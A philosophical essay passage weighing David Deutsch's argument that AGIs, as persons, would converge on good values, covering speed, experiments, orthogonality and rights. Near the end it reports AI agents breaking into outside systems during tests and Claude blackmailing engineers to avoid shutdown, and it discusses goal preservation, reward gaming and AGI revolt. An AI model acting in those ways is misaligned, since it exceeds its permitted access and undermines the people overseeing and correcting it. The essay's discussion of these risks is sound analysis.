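The formula is meant to reassure, because the world already contains many groups of 1,000 people. It could underestimate or overestimate a fast AGI, depending on the work. A thousand mathematicians can't finish a proof in a thousandth of the time if each step depends on the one before, but a single mind thinking 1,000 times faster could. On the other hand, a thousand people bring different experiences to a problem and can criticise one another's mistakes, which one fast mind might go on repeating. The formula also covers only one AGI, and there might be a great many.

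Deutsch doubts that AGIs would gain much from being numerous. On *Strange Loop* he argued that an AGI, as a person, would own the computer it ran on. To copy itself it would need another computer, whose owner would have to give up all rights to it, much as a kidney donor can't ask for the kidney back. An AGI that wanted more computing power would be more likely to buy an addition to its own computer. This is a proposal for how a society should treat AGIs, and a sensible one if they are people. But it wouldn't stop a developer from making copies before the law recognises AGIs as persons, or an AGI from copying itself illegally.

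His other argument is economic. Hellermark asked whether a billion intelligences at Deutsch's own level would be a massive advantage for humanity, and Deutsch said that "having two might be an advantage". He appealed to the law of comparative advantage, by which people gain from trade when they specialise in whatever they give up least to produce. He took it to imply that people are valuable because they differ. An exact clone would want the same perfect job as the original and would compete with them for it.

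A second identical surgeon can operate on a second patient, even though identical workers have little to gain from trading with each other. Competition between the surgeons may lower what each earns, but that is good for patients, and Hellermark had asked about the benefit to humanity. The copies' wages would not matter in a conflict.

Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president, asked Deutsch whether two copies of him working in parallel would achieve more than one. Deutsch said that two lifetimes in series would be better, "which is like immortality", whereas copies in parallel would do the same thing. This is a problem for the 1,000-people formula, because a faster mind gets its extra lifetimes in series. The copies would also probably not keep doing the same thing, since someone could give each one a different problem, and from then on they would learn different things.

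AGIs might also be able to share what they learned. Patel introduced a January 2025 essay, "What fully automated firms will look like", by saying that people overlook the collective advantages of AIs, which can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled". A thousand human specialists have to teach one another slowly, by talking and writing. If AGIs could merge what separate copies had learned, they would have the variety that Deutsch values and communicate faster than any human team.

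Deutsch makes a stronger point when he says that the world already has billions of creative people and wastes most of their creativity. If so, adding a billion more minds to the same institutions might achieve little, because the number of minds is not what limits progress. But this should also worry anyone who expects humans to keep up, because a much smaller population of AGIs could make faster progress by wasting less of its creativity.

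### How far experiments slow a fast thinker

Thinking is only part of research. Deutsch said on *Strange Loop* that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer who has to put up a satellite and wait three years for the data will still wait three years. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch used this argument against the idea of runaway AI, in which a machine keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate. To improve its hardware, the machine would have to do experiments, which take time "no matter how fast it thinks". Pinker made a similar point about clinical trials.

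Vaden Masrani extends this argument in the Increments discussion that Deep Dish transcribes. He says that a human with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that the step from a person with a supercomputer to an AGI is small compared with the invention of computers. His example is sleep, which scientists still can't fully explain. An AGI could generate and simulate theories about sleep very quickly, but testing them would mean recruiting participants, building apparatus and moving shipping containers across oceans.

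Ben Chugg agrees that experiments will always be the ultimate bottleneck, but he disagrees that a person with a computer is close to an AGI. He says a person can't offload everything, and most creative thinking still happens in people's heads, at "the speed of meat". He asks Masrani to imagine a duplicate Earth where everyone has a silicon brain running at something like light speed, and argues that the two societies would surely diverge rapidly. Masrani accepts that speed matters but still thinks the big leap has already happened. Richard, the Deep Dish author, sides with Chugg for a Popperian reason. He argues that if knowledge begins with conjecture, a mind that had read every book could do a huge amount of productive thinking before it needed to test anything.

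A made-up example shows how much depends on the kind of work. Suppose an AGI thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, so that a year's thought takes it about nine hours. Let *p* be the share of a human research project that goes on experiments nobody can hasten. The AGI finishes the whole project faster by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/1000).

If experiments take up 10 per cent of a project's time and only the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1000), or about 9.9. A ten-year project would then take a year of experiments and a little over three days of thought. If experiments take up half the time, the factor is about 2.

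By comparison, a human who can hand half of the thinking to an equally fast computer still has to do the other half at ordinary speed.

| Share of project spent on experiments | AGI's speed-up | Speed-up of human with computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Masrani's position looks reasonable in the bottom row, where the AGI is only about one and a half times as fast as the human with a computer. In such fields, even infinitely fast thinking could at most double the pace of work. In the middle row, at 10 per cent, the AGI is more than five times as fast, and in pure mathematics it is 500 times as fast, which supports Chugg and Richard. The human's figures also depend on how much thinking a person can hand over to the computer. If that share were 99 per cent instead of half, the human's speed-up in the middle row would rise to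 about 9.1, and Masrani would be nearly right there too.

The example assumes that the number of experiments needed is fixed. A fast thinker might design better experiments and need fewer, and many copies could run separate ones at the same time. Deutsch could reply that real experiments often raise problems nobody had thought of, so thinking far ahead of the evidence may be wasted effort.

Experiments also matter less outside research. Someone planning a negotiation, a fraud or a military campaign can do much of the work by thinking about what is already known, and a faster thinker can do more of it before the opponent acts. In a chess game with five minutes on each clock, a player who thinks 1,000 times faster than the opponent has the equivalent of about three and a half days.

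## Does being a person make an AI safe?

An AGI that thinks 1,000 times faster than its opponents is a danger only if its aims clash with theirs, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect worse aims from an AGI than from anyone else. In *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a February 2026 interview listed on Audible, the host asked why he believes AGIs "will pose no greater risk than humans". He believes this because he thinks persons can improve their values by thinking about them. He considers any AI that is not a person a tool, and he thinks engineers can make tools safe.

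### The argument from moral progress

Richard makes the argument about persons in *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer*, a 2025 Deep Dish essay whose critics he later answered. Deutsch holds that a mind which can create explanations can in principle explain anything, and Richard sees no reason to exempt morality. Philosophers and religious teachers propose moral explanations, others criticize them, and people keep the ones that best withstand criticism. A mind that can explain anything can therefore look for faults in its own values. Richard, who calls the paperclip story "exactly as silly as it sounds", concludes that such a mind will "converge upon good moral explanations" and that a mind more advanced than ours would also be morally better.

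His evidence is that science and technology accelerated during the same period that brought universal suffrage, animal rights and the abolition of slavery. He admits that moral and material progress may not advance at the same pace. Growing wealth could also explain part of the pattern, since people who own machines lose less by giving up slaves. If so, moral progress owes less to argument than he supposes.

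An old objection to treating morality this way is Hume's point that no set of facts entails that anyone ought to do anything. Deutsch replies, as Richard retells it in his Deep Dish follow-up, that nobody can derive a scientific law from observations either. Facts can still count against explanations in morality, as they do in physics. If a slave had written a bestselling book, it would not have logically disproved the claim that Providence intended black people for slavery, but it would have undermined people's explanations for that claim and might have led them to question their ideas of a good society.

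This is a believable account of how slavery lost its defenders, because slaveholders justified slavery with false claims about the people they owned. A paperclip maximiser needs no such justification, and it doesn't believe that paperclips are good for anyone or that humans deserve to become raw material, so a bestselling book by a human would give it nothing to reconsider.

Richard would reply that a creative mind doesn't have to stay as its makers left it. If an AGI's built-in instincts conflicted with its best moral explanations, he says, it could work around those instincts or reprogram itself, as humans do. In a 2021 interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Deutsch gave the example of people commemorated by a monument in the centre of Oxford, who let themselves be burnt at the stake rather than concede a point of doctrine. The doctrine was not in their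 genes, yet they held to it for years against every impulse that evolution had given them.

The martyrs' example shows that a mind can override its instincts. But Deutsch added that their ideology "happened to be false", and he suggested that some of them may have lacked the creativity to escape a mental trap set by their parents or superiors. So they were universal explainers who thought hard about their values and died for them, even though those values were wrong.

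### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

Afroz remarked that a paperclip maximiser could explain its own behaviour, which counts against the argument here. Richard conceded that his position on orthogonality had been "pretty confused". He had meant only that an intelligent being's goals would always be explicable in principle. That is a much weaker claim than convergence, since it would hold even for an AGI that was dismantling a city, as long as the AGI could explain why.

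Zershaaneh Qureshi, a researcher at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has a good analogy for the gap between understanding values and sharing them, quoted in the Audible notes to another episode. A scholar of the American South before the Civil War may know everything about why slave owners thought themselves justified and still not think slavery is justifiable. An AGI could likewise understand human morality without adopting it.

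An AGI might even have a reason to avoid changing its goals. A machine that wants to make paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer if its goals changed, so moral improvement would work against its current goal. Some philosophers dispute this argument. Rhys Southan and his co-authors, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, think a powerful AI might let people change its goals, though the host who interviewed Southan on a podcast doesn't fully agree. If they are right, Deutsch's side has one less objection to answer, but it still has to explain why an AGI would want to improve morally. An AGI that doesn't defend its goals against revision may also have no interest in revising them, and it would be as open to a change for the worse as to one for the better.

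Deutsch replied to Pinker that a creative system has to revise its values when its goals conflict, which would supply the motive. This is plausible for a mind with many goals, like a human mind. When someone's ambition conflicts with their loyalty to a friend, they have to think about which matters more, and the thinking sometimes changes them. But the pressure to revise comes from whichever goals conflict. A mind that cared about its own safety and power would have plenty of conflicts to resolve without ever needing to consider anybody else.

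### Whether there is anything to converge on

Convergence also requires better thinking to lead different minds to the same moral conclusions. Lance Bush, a psychology lecturer at Cornell and a reader quoted by Deep Dish, objects to Richard's phrase about keeping the "best" explanations, because people have different conceptions of what is best. He asks what conjecture and criticism would bring people to agree on a favourite colour or the best music. If values are like that, more intelligence will not make them converge. The argument therefore depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone prefers. Bush says this is what believers in orthogonality question.

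Richard didn't argue the point. He isn't sure about moral realism himself, though he is drawn to the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's view that goodness is a property of experience, so that people know directly that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. On this view, an AGI would know directly what is valuable only if it had experiences. Deutsch told Pinker that it inevitably would, because feeling is included in the "G" of AGI, while Pinker thought nobody could ever know. Even an AGI that felt pleasure would learn only that its own pleasure was good. It would need a further argument to care about anyone else's, and that argument has failed to persuade many humans.

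Moral realism also has supporters outside Deutsch's circle. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who until recently directed the British government-funded Safeguarded AI programme, discusses his turn towards it in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, and explains why he lowered his estimate of the probability of doom to 5 per cent. But some people who reject orthogonality don't expect intelligence to bring goodness. The orthogonality thesis was the core disagreement in Liron Shapira's debate with the writer Lumpenspace. One of Lumpenspace's reasons for dismissing the paperclip scenario, as summarised in the episode's chapter list, was that "it's boring". Yet Lumpenspace said no when Shapira asked whether the arc of intelligence bends toward morality, so an AGI that had no interest in paperclips might have no interest in people either.

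Even if there are moral truths and an AGI would come to act on them, it would disagree with humans wherever humans are wrong. Many people in slave societies saw abolitionists as a threat to property and public order, and people living with a morally superior AGI would have the same trouble telling whether its disagreement was a moral advance or a malfunction. They could ask for its reasons and, if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, eventually grasp them, but they would have to decide in the meantime whether to switch it off.

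### Dictators, and harm done early

Human history is the only evidence anyone has about how universal explainers behave, and it is mixed. Commenters on Richard's earlier review of Deutsch's book pointed out that people have worked on morality for millennia and remain capable of great evil. Richard agrees and cites factory farming. He puts the number of animals humans have bred and killed since it began at about two trillion, and he thinks that even on the most conservative assumptions our leap to universality has "almost certainly caused far more harm than it has alleviated". As he says, people who give animals no moral weight will weigh the harm differently, but wars are still evidence that universal explainers can do great evil.

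Even if an AGI's values would eventually converge on good ones, it might do serious harm first. In the Deep Dish essay, Richard raises this possibility and asks what an AGI's "pulling the wings off flies" phase would look like. He hopes that its need to test theories in the physical world would leave time for a dialogue. It would also start with access to humanity's best moral ideas, which no human infant has. But a dialogue requires both sides to want it, and an AGI that could quickly read all of moral philosophy could also quickly read every manual of fraud.

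When pressed on this, Richard restated the orthogonality thesis as the claim that nobody can force an AGI to do exactly what they want. He wrote in his Deep Dish follow-up that this version is "trivially true", because nobody can force another human to do that either: "That's the world we already live in!" He no longer thought "orthogonality" was the right name for the central problem, unless people were willing to apply the term to serial killers and ruthless dictators too.

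Safety writers can accept calling an AGI a person and still worry about it. If a misaligned AGI poses the same kind of danger as a dictator, the remaining issue is how large the danger is, and Richard's readers pressed him on that. Afroz, who is quoted there, says that people have little to fear from a random stranger in ordinary conditions because of human genetic programming, but that he would worry about the same stranger with superhuman powers. He adds that most dictators are not totally insulated from public opinion. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire and clerks who will collect taxes, and each of them can refuse. Such refusals have ended many tyrannies, but an AGI that could run copies of itself in those jobs would not face them.

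Richard admitted he had no "ironclad proof" that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath, and that the anti-doom camp's arguments had not reassured him. He still thinks AGIs would be people who can be persuaded by reason. But he ended up slightly closer to the doomers than when he began, and he is willing to invoke the precautionary principle, which he calls a dirty word for Deutsch. Ideally, he wants extremely capable AI tools and, for now, no successor species.

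### Raising AGIs as members of society

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch said it would be a crime against the AGI and against humanity to create one without giving it the means to join society as a person. He called giving it those means the only known way to stop something with a person's abilities from becoming immoral. The method has a long record with children. He thinks it works because of what Popper called traditions of criticism, the customs and institutions that let people challenge one another's ideas without wrecking their society. He recalled that before democracies existed, people had seemingly unanswerable arguments that 51 per cent of voters would tax the other 49 per cent into starvation, but nothing like that happened.

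On Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch said there is "only one kind of people", with no fundamental difference between adults and children or between humans and AGIs. In his view, a society should not give an AGI fewer rights, just as it does not give Einstein extra votes. He also said that Mary Shelley, the daughter of the philosopher William Godwin, wrote *Frankenstein* as a sort of allegory of a parent who fails to respect what he has made.

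Deutsch therefore opposes one common idea of AI safety, which is to install bits of program that extinguish certain thoughts, such as how many paperclips the AI could make today. He told Cowen that his main worry about advanced AIs was that people would enslave them in this way. He thinks this would make an AGI far less creative, leave its remaining creativity just as dangerous, and give it a legitimate moral reason to rebel. "Slaves often rebel," he said, and when they are potentially more powerful than their masters, the results are bad. Two years later he told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible route to an AGI catastrophe, though he guessed that people would not make the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

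Deutsch's warning about a revolt is hard to reconcile with his assurance that humans and AIs "will never be other than equal" in any important sense. If AGIs could be powerful enough to make a revolt catastrophic, an unprovoked attack by them could be catastrophic too. Treating them justly would remove one motive for violence, but human beings have others, and free citizens have started most of the wars that free countries have fought.

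Cowen then asked whether designers could make AGIs no more enslaved to their preferences than nature has made us. Deutsch said that would be acceptable, although he denied that nature has enslaved anyone. Evolution did give humans a fondness for children and a dislike of watching others suffer, and nobody regards that as enslavement. If a designer may do the same for an AGI, leaving it free to reconsider later, then a good deal of alignment research is compatible with its rights. Deutsch's argument rules out the thought filter, but it still allows designers to choose kind inclinations for a mind to start with, which is arguably what a responsible parent would do if genes were as easy to edit as code.

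Critics also argue that rights and upbringing work among humans because humans are alike. Children are born with roughly the same social instincts, and none grows up strong enough to overpower a city. Deutsch estimates that at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion. He thinks people could do even better with AGIs if they took the problem seriously, partly because the makers would have a stake in society's survival and would know they were doing something new.

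That rate comes from separate people with separate childhoods, so one bad outcome tells you little about the next child. Copies of a program share a childhood, so if the original has turned out well, its copies will probably start well too. But if it has turned out badly, someone could be running 100 million copies of the one-in-100-million case. Equal voting also works only if nobody can manufacture voters. Deutsch's rule that each new AGI must own its computer would slow the copying, but a rich AGI could buy computers for its copies, as parents buy houses for their children.

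Deutsch's proposal also needs preparation. He said it will be "imperative" to adjust the law, including laws about education, when people are on the brink of discovering AGI. In the same conversation he compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, who cannot know what technology starships will use. But somebody has to work out how to educate an AGI before the first one exists, and if only a single idea is missing, people may get little warning that they are close to discovering AGI.

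### AIs that are not persons

Deutsch expects ordinary engineering to be enough for AI short of AGI. In his example of driverless cars, people argue politically about how safe the cars must be, perhaps ten or 100 times safer than a human driver, and engineers then meet the standard. He doesn't promise that nobody will die, and recalls that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. Some of his readers go further and infer that an uncreative AI will be easy to stop, since people can always think of something it can't.

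Events in the summer of 2026 count against that inference. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated.

Anthropic has since reviewed incidents in which its own Claude models got into outside systems during tests. If Deutsch is right about LLMs, these AIs reached systems nobody had meant them to reach without being creative in his sense.

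Deutsch's defenders had offered a way to interpret these events before they happened. In his Deep Dish follow-up, Richard had classed lying and the gaming of rewards by LLMs as "mundane alignment problems", important but separate from the problem of AGI. Igor, one of his readers, noted that such faults also make for a bad product, so companies have a reason to fix them. On this view, a break-in during a test is a product defect, like a faulty brake. Scepticism about doom survived the summer. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) discussed the incidents with Kaplan, who did not change his mind.

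The reading is fair about the remedy, since better isolation and monitoring are engineering. The comparison with brakes is less convincing, because a faulty brake doesn't try to escape its test. Engineers who build secure systems do plan for intelligent opponents, but they usually expect those opponents to be outside the product. Richard had dismissed an earlier scare, in which Claude blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, by saying that researchers had prompted it to play-act. That answer doesn't apply to Hugging Face, a real company whose systems the agents entered.

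None of this tests whether AGIs would converge on good values. Deutsch denies that present models are persons, so he can't infer from their conduct, good or bad, how a person would turn out. A real test would need an AGI that met his standard for personhood, grew up with rights among people who argued with it, and had time to change its mind, none of which was true of the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation.

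Someone who thinks the mathematical results of 2026 already show creativity in Deutsch's sense will conclude that some of the first artificial persons broke into a company's systems while working for owners who had given them no rights. On that view, the break-ins look rather like the revolt he warned about.
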